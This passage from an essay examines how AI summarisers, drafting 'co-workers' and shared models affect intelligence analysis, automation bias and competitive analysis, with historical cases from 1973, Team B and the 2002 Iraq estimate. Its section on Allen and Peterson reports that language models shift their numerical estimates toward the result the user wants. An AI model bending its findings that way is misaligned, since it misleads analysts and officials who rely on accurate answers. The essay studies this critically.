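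Models may already summarise at least as well as people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the usual evidence: readers often prefer model summaries, model judges rate them higher, and they contain fewer invented statements. It also objects that model judges can favour text written by models, and that human writers are marked down for deliberately adding useful context. Readers who haven't seen the reports can also prefer a smooth summary without knowing what it left out. But an analyst with 500 reports and one morning has to choose between an imperfect summary of all 500 and a careful reading of perhaps 50.

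### How unread material shapes what comes next

Filters improve through feedback from analysts. At NGA, image-recognition software helps analysts choose which pictures to open, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The agency then structures the analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. Rear Admiral Michael Baker called this process a "virtuous data cycle" in June 2026.

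Analysts' feedback probably corrects the filter's errors on the items they open. They mark the 9,999 false alarms as useless, and the next version of the filter passes fewer of them. But nobody marks the ten lost items as important, because nobody reads them. An agency that measured recall only on marked items would find that the filter had caught 90 out of 90. If most of the lost items are calls in the border dialect, the new training data will contain many important calls in other dialects but hardly any in this one, and the next filter may score the dialect even lower. The method in *OmitEHR* carries a similar risk, because it would treat anything that doctors habitually leave out as unimportant.

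The agency can break this loop by adding what the stratified audit finds to the training data. A model won't learn much about a dialect from three calls, but the calls would show engineers what kind of examples to collect.

Managers decide where to put linguists, satellite time and listening stations partly by using the same marks to see which sources produced useful reports. A border station whose calls never reach a short list looks like a waste of money, and managers may reassign its linguists or close it. After that, even a perfect filter can't recover the missed calls. If an INR analyst later remembers that this army moves fuel every October and asks for recordings from the border, there may be none to search.

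## How a model's answer becomes an analyst's judgement

Although an analyst can't weigh a report that a filter has discarded, she can dispute a model's interpretation of the reports that reach her. The CIA's planned AI "co-workers" would also take part in interpretation. Deputy director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that they would "help draft key judgments" and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, Defense One reported. Key judgements are the short conclusions at the top of an assessment, and may be all that a busy official reads. The older AI described in *The Incalculable Element* (Brown, 2024) did very different work, mining sensor data and spotting irregularities in surveillance pictures.

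Ellis stressed that people would continue to make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. That promise is easy to keep formally, because an analyst who approves a key judgement drafted by a model has made the decision, even if she would have reached a different conclusion from the reports alone. Whether she had her own view before she saw the model's matters more.

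The CIA has already gone further in at least one case. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report that AI wrote with no human involvement, and reports that AI co-workers will be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. Defense One reported more cautiously that the CIA had used AI "to generate" the report, which leaves open whether people chose the subject or checked the text.

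### From the question to the review

Suppose the DIA analyst has all the reporting on the massed army, including the agent's remark about Friday, and hasn't yet decided what it means. She asks the model to help plan the paper, and it returns four sub-questions: how many troops there are, how much fuel they have, whether they have field hospitals, and how soon they could cross the border. All four are about whether the army *can* attack, and none is about what its government would gain. The answer contains no errors for her to correct, but if she accepts the list, she will spend the day measuring capability, and her paper will probably be more alarming than one that started from motive.

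Next the analyst asks the model for possible explanations. Debora Pfaff, an associate professor of research at the National Intelligence University, argued in June 2026 that generative AI may narrow analysts' thinking by driving them towards the most mainstream interpretations. She thinks this influence starts well before analysts reach a conclusion, when the model helps to frame the problem and sets out the options. She also expects analysts to give machine-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative.

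Pfaff bases her argument on research into how people think together with their tools and colleagues. She reports no experiment in which analysts with a model became more conventional than analysts without one. One of her supporting points is weak. She notes that a language model, if asked, will reply that it can't generate new knowledge, but a model's description of itself comes from its training, so it is poor evidence of what the model can do.

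The way models choose words further supports her main claim. If the true explanation is an unusual one (the government is staging a crisis before an election, for example) and the model includes it in 2 per cent of its answers, an analyst would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, since 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95. Asking for unlikely explanations would raise the odds a lot, but the analyst has little reason to do so when the model has already given a good list of likely ones.

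The co-worker then drafts the key judgement: "The army is likely preparing a limited attack within two weeks." The analyst changes "two weeks" to "the coming weeks", describes the sources and adds the agent's remark as a caveat. She has now edited every line and can honestly call the paper hers. But if she had started from the agent's remark, she might have written a paper about an exercise and mentioned the attack only as a caveat.

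When an analyst asks the model to compare her draft with the tradecraft standards, it may well catch a missing statement about the quality of a source, which would be useful. It can check whether the draft discusses an alternative much more easily than whether that alternative is the one worth discussing. A weak alternative that takes one sentence to refute will meet the formal requirement and will probably leave her more confident than before. If the model misread an officer's slang when it drafted the judgement, it will probably misread it again when it tests the draft.

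The draft then goes to her manager. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Daniel Suitor of Legion Intelligence points out that when an analyst pastes part of a report into a model, she knows what she left out but the reviewer doesn't. Suitor's company sells AI to intelligence agencies and would benefit if they worried about this, but he seems right. The manager also loses some of the usual clues to problems in the analysis. A clumsy paragraph in the middle of an argument often means that the analyst hasn't worked something out, but a model will smooth that paragraph along with the rest. If he uses the same model to check whether the evidence supports the draft, the check isn't independent of the model's original answer.

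Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. One agent could then choose the sub-questions, a second propose explanations and a third write the draft before any person had read a report. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) warns that an error in such arrangements may spread from one answer into a chain of execution, evaluation and re-planning. An analyst who objected to the first step would have to redo all the others, perhaps an hour before the deadline.

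### What experiments on people have measured

Psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, for decades. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and military work. They attributed the bias to limited attention, since people are especially likely to skip their own check when they already have a lot to think about. That describes an analyst in a crisis fairly well. But the machines in that review were older decision aids, such as cockpit alarms, which give a signal without an argument. A language model also gives fluent reasons for its answer, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* predicts that these will make the answer more credible. This is plausible, though clearly stated reasons might also make a bad answer easier to catch.

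Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, ran the best-known study of automation bias in national security, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Those who knew nothing about it were slightly wary, and those who knew a lot were more balanced. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the advice didn't come from a language model and most of the participants had no military training.

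*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) deals with the second problem by comparing the general public with people at the US Military Academy, which trains army officers. Each participant judges whether ten aircraft are friendly or hostile from three features: the wing's taper, the wingtip's shape and the tail's shape. After the first answer, the participant receives a recommendation that is randomly right or wrong, and can keep or change the answer. In a control condition, participants are told that their team couldn't reach them, and they can't revise their answers. The experiment can therefore separate automation bias from its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

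*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) ran a similar test in medicine, with a more difficult judgement. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue, both alone and with an AI system's estimate, sometimes under time pressure. The study counted a case as automation bias when the participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, but the AI's estimate and the participant's assisted estimate were both on the wrong side. It calculated these cases as a share of all assisted estimates.

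Measuring automation bias as a share of all assisted estimates can make the problem look small. Suppose participants make 1,000 assisted estimates and the AI is wrong in 100 of them. In 80 of those 100 cases the participant had the right answer alone, and in 40 of the 80 the AI's estimate changes it to a wrong one. The rate of automation bias is 40 in 1,000, or 4 per cent, but participants gave up the right answer in half the cases where they had it and the AI was wrong. The second figure matters more for agencies that share a model, because a model's mistake spreads only if analysts who would have been right alone accept it. The first figure would be tiny for a very accurate system even if participants accepted every mistake it made.

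*Stuck on Suggestions* also measures anchoring, the pull of a number a person has already seen. A pathologist whose own estimate is 20 per cent may move to 35 after seeing the AI's estimate of 60, even if she doesn't accept it. In the same way, an intelligence analyst could reject the model's estimate of an 80 per cent chance of attack, settle on 60, and feel that she has exercised independent judgement.

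Both experiments collect people's unaided answers, so they can show when advice overturns a view that somebody already holds. But a co-worker's draft often arrives before the analyst has formed a view. To measure the effect of seeing the draft first, an experimenter would have to give it to some analysts at the start, make others commit to a conclusion before seeing it, and compare the two groups' conclusions on old cases with known outcomes. I expect the first group would follow the draft more closely, but experiments on aircraft recognition can't show by how much. Experiments with human forecasters are somewhat closer to this kind of judgement, and they also bear on shared errors.

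Language models are themselves prone to anchoring. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that models' numerical estimates often shifted towards a number in the prompt, by amounts that varied between models. The experiment had no human participants, but it suggests a risk for analysts. An analyst who types "I put the chance of an attack at about 70 per cent, do you agree?" may get an answer of 65 per cent and treat it as a second opinion, when a neutral question would have produced 40.

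### When the model follows the analyst

A model can also shift its conclusion towards the one its user seems to want. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested fourteen models for this with hospital price data they had invented, so they knew the right answer. Some of the 50 hospitals merged, and their prices then rose by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and not at all in three others. By the end of the period the average effect was 4.17 per cent. Standard methods that pool all the months give about 2 per cent, because the increases took time to appear, and Allen and Peterson rate an answer of that size as good but not ideal.

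Each model got the same data with one of three requests. The neutral one asked it to determine the effect of mergers on prices. The other two began "I want to show", and asked it to show either that hospitals raised prices or that they didn't. Allen and Peterson ran each combination 30 times (15 for the Gemini models, which cost more), and repeated everything with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 responses in all. If *μ_N* is a model's average estimate for the neutral request and *μ_P* its average under pressure to find no increase, they measure how far it gave way as

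$$\frac{\mu_N-\mu_P}{\mu_N}.$$

A model scores 0.75 if its answer falls from 2 per cent under neutral questioning to 0.5 per cent under pressure, and 0 if the pressure doesn't change its answer.

The models that were most accurate on the neutral request tended to shift their estimates most towards what the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all cut their estimates sharply when the user wanted to find no effect. The opposite request tended to raise estimates. Allen and Peterson suggest this is because a more capable model can find more defensible ways to analyse the data and can better infer what its user hopes for. This would be awkward for an agency, because choosing the model with the best test scores could also mean choosing the most compliant one.

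One could object that "I want to show" sounds like a request for a one-sided case, which a helpful assistant might reasonably supply. Allen and Peterson answer that helpfulness could change how a model presents a result but not the size of the effect it reports. That seems right for analysts, who need an accurate number whatever result they hoped for. It is less clear that the finding generalizes. The shop data have the same structure as the hospital data, so repeating the test with them rules out a quirk about hospitals but doesn't test a different kind of problem. Fourteen models are too few to establish a law relating accuracy to compliance, and all of them now have successors. No human analysts took part, and conflicting reports about an army rarely allow a calculation with a known answer.

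If the finding does carry over, it complicates the worry about shared models. Earlier, ten analysts who asked one model the same question mostly got the same answer. But if a DIA analyst who suspects an attack asks for signs of an attack, and an INR analyst who suspects an exercise asks for signs of an exercise, the same model may reinforce both suspicions.

A little algebra shows when a model brings analysts together and when it drives them apart. Let *a* be an analyst's own estimate of the chance of an attack, *m* the model's answer to a neutral question, and *λ* the extent to which the model follows her leaning, so that she receives *m* + *λ*(*a* − *m*). If she gives that answer a weight of *w*, her final estimate is

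$$j=(1-w)\,a+w\,[\,m+\lambda(a-m)\,].$$

The model multiplies the gap between any two analysts' estimates by 1 − *w*(1 − *λ*). The table shows three analysts who begin at 20, 50 and 80 per cent, with a neutral answer of 40 per cent and equal weight for the analyst and the model (*w* = 0.5).

| What the model does | *λ* | INR | CIA | DIA | Gap between INR and DIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody asks it | – | 20% | 50% | 80% | 60 points |
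| Ignores the analyst's leaning | 0 | 30% | 45% | 60% | 30 points |
| Repeats the analyst's own estimate | 1 | 20% | 50% | 80% | 60 points |
| Goes further than the analyst | 1.4 | 16% | 52% | 88% | 72 points |

With a model that ignores their leanings, the three analysts agree more than their own reading of the evidence justifies. When the model only repeats each analyst's estimate, the estimates are the same as without it, but each analyst now has several fluent paragraphs in support and may report the estimate with higher confidence. In the last row, the analysts' estimates are further apart, although none of them has learned anything new about the army.

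A compliant model would therefore preserve disagreement between agencies, but the disagreement wouldn't be useful. When DIA and INR disagree because only one has read the embassy cables, they can resolve the dispute by sharing them. They can do little to resolve a disagreement that arises because each agency leaned a different way and the model agreed with both. Coordination would probably also get harder, because each side would bring a longer and better-written case to the meeting.

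Compliance can also produce false agreement if the analysts already lean the same way. An instruction in an integrator's template to show evidence of hostile intent pushes every answer in the same direction, whatever the analyst thinks. The same happens if most analysts in the capital expect a war and word their questions accordingly. I suspect both effects will occur in the same office, with a new analyst who has no view of the army adopting the model's answer, and a specialist of twenty years wording her questions so that the answer matches her own view.

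### Do models widen analysts' thinking?

Supporters of these tools expect nearly the opposite of what Pfaff fears. They argue that analysts consider too few explanations because they have too little time, and that a model can suggest more explanations while also saving time. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that with good tools an analyst can carry out every step of the work quickly and also record it, including the alternative hypotheses and source biases that a finished paper usually leaves out. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025), two of whom work in the CIA's digital directorate and one of whom has retired from it, argue for closer human-AI work. They admit that their ideas depend on substantial advances in AI and ask for research to start. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns that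 without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. That risk is a reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that analysts judge better with models.

The claim about hypotheses is probably true for a single analyst. Few people can list eight explanations for a troop movement at the end of a long day, but a model can do it in seconds. Some will be poor, but the analyst can discard those, and one may be an explanation she would never have considered.

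The agencies together may not consider more explanations, even if each analyst does. Suppose that, without a model, the CIA analyst thinks of an attack, an exercise and a bluff. DIA's thinks of an attack, an exercise and a resupply after losses, and INR's thinks of an exercise, a bluff and a show of strength for voters at home. Between them they have five explanations. Now suppose they all ask the same model, which suggests an attack, an exercise, a bluff and a routine rotation of troops. If they simply adopt its list, each analyst has four explanations instead of three and could truthfully report that the tool broadened her thinking. But the group now has only those same four, having lost the resupply and the show of strength.

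If analysts write down their own explanations first and then add the model's, the group ends up with six explanations, which is better than either alternative. Whether Pfaff or the supporters are right may therefore depend on the order in which analysts work. A compliant model reduces this benefit a little, because an analyst who tells it which explanation she favours may get back a list of variations on that one. Allen and Peterson recommend asking the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms, which takes a few minutes and would at least show her whether the answer depends on the wording.

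The promised record of the analyst's reasoning has a similar weakness. If a model generates ten alternatives and the software logs them, a reviewer may conclude that the analyst weighed all ten when she only glanced at three. The log would be much more informative if it showed what she wrote before consulting the model and what she changed afterwards.

Models can save analysts time. A Salesforce executive cited by ExecutiveBiz says AI will free human analysts to concentrate on strategic decisions. In the same article, Eric Miller, an adviser on open-source intelligence at DIA, expects AI to help make sense of the data and then wants to automate the next step, "because if we're creating more products, we need to get it out even quicker." Miller is describing an office that uses the time it saves to publish more. If a model cuts the work on a paper from eight hours to four and managers then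 ask for two papers a day, the analyst has no more time to think about the army than before, and she has a second subject to worry about.

Justin Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed and easily readable output gradually make it harder for analysts to hold back a judgement, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error. He does not measure this effect, but agencies could look for it in their own files by checking whether analysts who got AI co-workers spent longer on each question or wrote more papers, and whether they still wrote "we don't know" as often as before.

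Some of the time a model saves is time analysts would have spent thinking. An analyst who reads forty dull reports to write one paragraph may notice that the army moved its fuel a week earlier than it did last October. Pfaff adds that junior analysts learn to judge evidence partly by discussing drafts with their mentors, and that a model that writes the draft can reduce this discussion. If she is right, the harm will appear years later, when those analysts are reviewers who have to catch their co-workers' mistakes.

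## Competitive analysis and the errors it was meant to catch

Long before they had language models, intelligence agencies worried that their analysts would all make the same mistake. Their main remedy is competitive analysis, in which separate teams or agencies judge the same question so that one can expose another's mistakes. If DIA's paper on the massed army starts from the army's fuel and INR's starts from what the army's government would gain, an official who reads both will see a disagreement that neither paper would have revealed alone.

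A second team of analysts can catch the first team's mistakes only when they come from something the two teams don't share. If both teams are sure that a particular army never fights in autumn, a fresh translation of an intercepted call won't help. Intelligence agencies use several forms of competitive analysis, and each needs a different kind of independence.

| Form | How it works | What has to be independent |
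|---|---|---|
| Rival teams | Two groups answer the same question, often from the same files | Assumptions, and the way somebody picks the members |
| Separate agencies with recorded dissents | Each agency judges for itself and can put its disagreement in the joint text | Expertise and incentives, and evidence where possible |
| Devil's advocate | A colleague argues against the draft because managers assigned the job | Incentives, since the advocate needs a career that doesn't depend on agreeing |
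| Red team | A group thinks through the problem as the adversary would | Assumptions, particularly about what the adversary wants |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | An analyst scores every item of evidence against every explanation | The list of explanations, which mustn't come from the favoured one |

### Israel in 1973

In autumn 1973 Israel faced almost the same question as the one in the example. The Egyptian army was massing along the Suez Canal, and Israeli analysts had to decide whether it would attack or was only holding an exercise. Military Intelligence, the only agency that produced the country's national assessment, thought war was unlikely until shortly before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October.

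Before the 1973 war, Israeli military intelligence analysts believed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the concept". It had been a fair account of Egyptian thinking, but President Sadat abandoned the aircraft condition in late 1972. The analysts saw Egypt's troops and bridging equipment and explained them as parts of an exercise. On 1 October, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Southern Command, wrote that the exercise might be cover for a war, but his superior didn't send the paper on to headquarters.

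The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, wanted Military Intelligence to have competitors. The Foreign Ministry and Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, built up research units. Military Intelligence set up a small review unit to argue against the prevailing view. Israelis call it *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Junior analysts also got a way to send dissenting opinions to senior people. If it had existed earlier, Siman-Tov's paper might have reached them.

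These reforms did more to add independent analysts than independent sources of evidence. Military Intelligence still ran the main eavesdropping unit, so its new rivals depended on it for much of what they read. The review unit was in place when Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, but Israel was surprised again, this time because Military Intelligence believed that Hamas didn't want a major war. The reforms may still have been useful, since nobody counts the bad assessments that a critic corrected in time.

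It does fit an old complaint about devil's advocates, which is that they become a ritual. Managers can record the objection and carry on, because they know the advocate would have objected to anything. Experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001 give this complaint some support. People who really disagreed with a group stimulated more original thinking than people who were playing the part, and the role-players could even lead a group to come up with more arguments for its original view. The groups weren't intelligence analysts, but the result suggests that an agency gets more from finding analysts who really disagree, as Siman-Tov did, than from appointing somebody to imitate them.

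### Team A and Team B

The United States tried a rival team three years after the Israeli surprise. Some members of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, thought the National Intelligence Estimates underestimated Soviet nuclear forces. In 1975 William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put off their proposal for a competing assessment. His successor, George Bush, accepted it the next year.

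Team A was the usual group of government analysts, who were already writing the 1976 estimate. Team B was three panels of outsiders, which studied low-altitude air defence, missile accuracy, and Soviet strategic policy and objectives (Cahn 1993, *How We Got Oversold on Overkill*). The last panel, led by the Harvard professor Richard Pipes, became famous, and people who write about Team B usually mean this panel.

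Pipes's panel worked from the same secret data as the official estimators, so it could challenge their interpretation but was unlikely to catch a mistake in the data. It also had a mandate to see whether the data supported a more threatening picture. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organisers chose members known for a more sombre view than the agencies' consensus.

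The report's best argument concerned "mirror-imaging", the habit of expecting Soviet leaders to behave as American ones would. Americans generally thought of nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B said the estimators assumed without evidence that Moscow did too. A memorandum in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, supported much of the criticism. It agreed that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives, but called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic".

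The official estimates had been wrong before. Raymond Garthoff, a historian who had worked on such estimates, reports in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the official forecast in 1964 was 400 to 700 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. Air Force intelligence dissented and forecast 600 to 900. The true number was 1,371. The dissenters were closer, but a president who treated the gap between the two forecasts as a measure of the uncertainty would have been badly misled. Official estimators in those years assumed that Moscow wanted only enough missiles for a satisfactory deterrent.

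Team B's own forecasts were often wrong in the opposite direction. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It worried that Moscow would turn its mobile SS-20 missiles into intercontinental ones, which never happened. It was also alarmed that nobody had found a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound. The panel wrote that this absence was "difficult to understand" given how much Moscow was spending on the research, and might mean that some systems were already in use. By that reasoning, there was evidence of a threat whether or not anyone found a system. The panel's objection to the official estimate was stronger. The estimate flatly predicted that the Soviets had little chance of success in the next ten years, even though the agencies admitted knowing little about the research.

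In his chapter for the CIA, Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong. He had helped negotiate arms-control agreements that several Team B members distrusted, and Cahn worked on arms control for the Carter administration, so neither is a neutral judge, but the number of bombers doesn't depend on their politics. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the exercise, arguing that some of the analytical habits Team B criticised persist in American assessments today. That is compatible with Garthoff's figures, since Team B could have been right about those habits and still made worse forecasts than the analysts it criticised.

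The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published the official review, *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, in 1978. The committee thought the two technical panels had worked well, with real exchange between the sides. It was much more critical of Pipes's panel, finding that the choice of members had determined the outcome in advance. It also found that the agencies had made the debate uneven by sending fairly junior specialists to face famous and articulate outsiders.

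Three senators added separate views, and the main disagreement about rival teams is still the one they had. Gary Hart wrote that the exercise was a political effort to make the estimate bleaker, and that agencies could already record dissents. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to choose people who disagreed with the estimators, because the aim was to learn why earlier estimates had misled their readers. Malcolm Wallop wanted more such teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence.

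Moynihan is right if the team's job is to find weak assumptions, since people who share an assumption are bad at noticing it. But a panel chosen for its sombre views would probably have reached a sombre conclusion whatever the files contained. Readers should therefore have checked each of its arguments and given very little weight to the fact that it reached that conclusion. The committee recommended broadly representative panels, which avoid this problem but may argue less sharply.

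Wallop also complained that the committee had refused to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. He argued that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. This seems correct, but by that test the later evidence counts against the panel he was defending.

### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

*It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a 2004 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, blamed the Team B concept for the intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and the Iraq war. The Iraq estimate suggests nearly the opposite, that the agencies made too little use of organised challenge. They wrote it in about three weeks, after senators asked for an estimate before voting on whether to authorise war. According to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004), it stated that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was "reconstituting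 its nuclear weapons program". After the invasion, inspectors found no such weapons and no revived nuclear programme.

The nuclear judgement depended heavily on aluminium tubes. According to *Alluminium tubes*, a repost of a New York Times investigation, the agencies had agreed that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme, but that Saddam Hussein had never given up his ambition to do so. Then in early 2001 they learned of a plan to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes from Hong Kong.

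CIA analysts thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employs centrifuge engineers, found that their dimensions were poorly suited to a centrifuge but matched those of an artillery rocket Iraq already made. Energy was right, and both it and INR recorded their dissent in the estimate.

The two dissents were less separate than they appear. INR wrote that it accepted the judgement of Energy's experts on the tubes, so on the technical question readers had one expert opinion, endorsed by two departments. On the larger question, Energy still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, while INR thought the remaining evidence too weak. The Senate committee later sided with INR that the evidence did "not add up to a compelling case for reconstitution", as reprinted in OnTheIssues' *the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous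 report on Iraq* (2004). The Silberman-Robb commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, called the other evidence "very thin", according to findings on OnTheIssues. Energy's engineers had good independent grounds for doubting the tubes, but their department seems to have accepted the common assumption about Saddam for everything else.

A recorded dissent also doesn't help people who never hear of it. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) found that when senior officials first discussed the tubes publicly in September 2002, they spoke as if nobody disagreed. After the institute disclosed the dissent, the administration admitted that it existed but tried to discredit it.

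The agencies argued much less about biological weapons, and their evidence was worse. It came largely from an Iraqi engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence an invented story about having worked on mobile factories for biological weapons. DIA circulated almost a hundred reports of his claims, although American officers had almost no opportunity to question him. Other human sources seemed to confirm his story, but DIA had already identified one of them as a fabricator, and the warning didn't reach the people who wrote the estimate. The National Security Archive notes a broader suspicion that some Iraqi exiles supplied intelligence to influence American policy.

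No agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, though the Air Force doubted that Iraq's drones were meant to deliver such weapons. A reader who trusted agreement among the agencies would therefore have been more confident about biological weapons than about the nuclear programme. But the agencies agreed about the mobile factories largely because they all relied on reports from the same source, Curveball, while the dispute over the tubes arose because one agency had engineers who could examine the question themselves.

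The central finding of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) was that most of the estimate's main judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by" the reporting, as Kerr quotes it. The committee blamed a series of failures "particularly in analytical trade craft", according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). It described groupthink, a shared presumption so strong that analysts read ambiguous evidence as proof and managers didn't use the red teams and devil's advocates available to them. It also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying over the doubts, so a conclusion that began as "possibly" could be stated as fact in the next paper.

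It is harder to say whether the agencies' incentives were independent. The January 2004 report excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the sudden shift from earlier assessments suggested undue political influence but didn't prove it. The Senate committee and the Silberman-Robb commission found no evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their conclusions, though the commission accepted that the atmosphere discouraged doubt. Analysts who expect a war can usually tell which conclusion will be welcome without being given an order, and that pressure would have affected several agencies at once.

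So the agencies shared sources, assumptions and possibly pressures well before any of them had a language model. An agency with AI should be compared with this imperfect system, not with fully independent analysts. A shared model could even have helped in 2002, for instance by tracing several alarming papers back to Curveball. But it could also have weakened the best check the agencies had. Suppose analysts at the CIA, INR and Energy had all asked one model whether such tubes suited a centrifuge, and it had wrongly answered yes. Energy's engineers might have trusted their own calculations. INR, which had no centrifuge engineers, would have had to choose between the model's confident answer and one department's dissent.

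### The 2004 act and Directive 203

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 led to the tradecraft standards. The Silberman-Robb commission on weapons of mass destruction didn't report until the following March, although McMahon writes that the act incorporated its findings. The act requires the Director of National Intelligence to set up a process for alternative analysis (also called red-team analysis in the act) of the agencies' conclusions. The director must also make sure that agencies regularly conduct competitive analysis and that policymakers learn where the agencies differ.

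These duties are sensible, but the act requires agencies to conduct alternative analysis only "as appropriate". It also has no test for whether an alternative team is independent, so three officials from the same office who read the same reports could satisfy it.

More detailed rules followed in Directive 203. ODNI's *Objectivity* dates the standards to 2007 and their revision to 2015. The current text is *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. Several of its requirements address the Iraq failures quite directly. To counter layering, analysts should beware of the influence of existing judgements. They must explain whether a major judgement has changed since the last paper. They must also analyse alternatives, especially where the uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would matter a great deal. If two agencies differ significantly, their customers should hear about it. An analyst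 who thinks colleagues are breaking the rules can complain to an independent official, the ombuds, though usually only after trying her own agency's procedures.

The rule on describing sources is probably the most useful of these against another Curveball. The description covers a source's access, motives and possible bias, and whether anyone has validated him. If papers from three agencies each described the same unvalidated defector, a careful reader might realise that all three relied on one witness.

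A shared model is harder to spot this way. Under the directive, analysts should describe the quality of their "methodologies". An agency could take that word to include a model, but McMahon points out that the text never explicitly addresses technology's role in analysis. DIA and INR could each write papers that meet every standard but began from the same machine-written summary. The rules may also change, since all the community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction", according to a notice in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*.

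### Trials of competing hypotheses

An analyst can also try to test competing explanations herself. The best-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation. She pays most attention to evidence that fits some explanations but not others, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it.

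The reasoning is easiest to see with probabilities, although Heuer's method normally uses simpler marks. The value of an item *E* for telling an attack from an exercise is the ratio

$$\frac{P(E\mid\text{attack})}{P(E\mid\text{exercise})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that the item is no help at all, however alarming it looks. With invented figures for the massed army, the table might be:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it before an attack | Chance of seeing it in an exercise | Ratio |
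|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel trucks move forward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Tents that could be a field hospital | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| An agent hears that troops will go home on Friday | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If the three items are otherwise unrelated, multiplying their unrounded ratios gives about 0.44. An analyst who began with even odds should therefore end at about a 31 per cent chance of attack. Without the method, she might have counted two items that look like preparations for war against one that suggests peace.

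The table doesn't correct for missing evidence or hypotheses. If the agent's remark never reached the analyst, the first two rows would leave her at 57 per cent. There is no column for a bluff if nobody thought of one, and analysts who all take their hypotheses from one model's list will miss the same ones.

Controlled trials give the method little support. Paul Lehner and colleagues tested it on a complex case in 2008. It reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis, even though the technique is meant for professionals. The study was small, with 24 participants.

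In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami published a more relevant trial. Fifty intelligence analysts judged the probabilities of several hypotheses from evidence that let the researchers calculate the correct probabilities. Half had just been trained in the method and used it, while the others worked however they liked. The trained group was better at telling which information was useful, but its probability judgements were slightly less accurate and less consistent. In a related analysis in 2019, Dhami, Ian Belton and Mandel found that trained analysts didn't follow all the steps, and found mixed evidence of reduced bias.

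Supporters can fairly object that recent trainees working on a short artificial problem differ from an experienced team with weeks to work. The method also leaves a record that colleagues can challenge, a benefit these experiments weren't designed to measure. But agencies have taught the method for decades, so the burden should now be on its supporters to show that it makes judgements more accurate.

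In the 2018 trial, a simple statistical procedure worked better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, and the average error fell by 61 per cent. Averaging works because one analyst's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. The analysts had worked separately, without a common draft or model to push their mistakes in the same direction.

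## What shared errors do to independent checks

Averaging would have helped the analysts in the 2018 trial much less if they had relied on the same model. If DIA and INR both get their count of troops on the border from the same model, the average of their counts will be about as wrong as either count.

### The effective number of judgements

One can measure this loss by estimating how many fully independent judgements would be as informative as the ones the agencies have. That number rises with the number of judgements the agencies have and falls as the errors in them become more alike.

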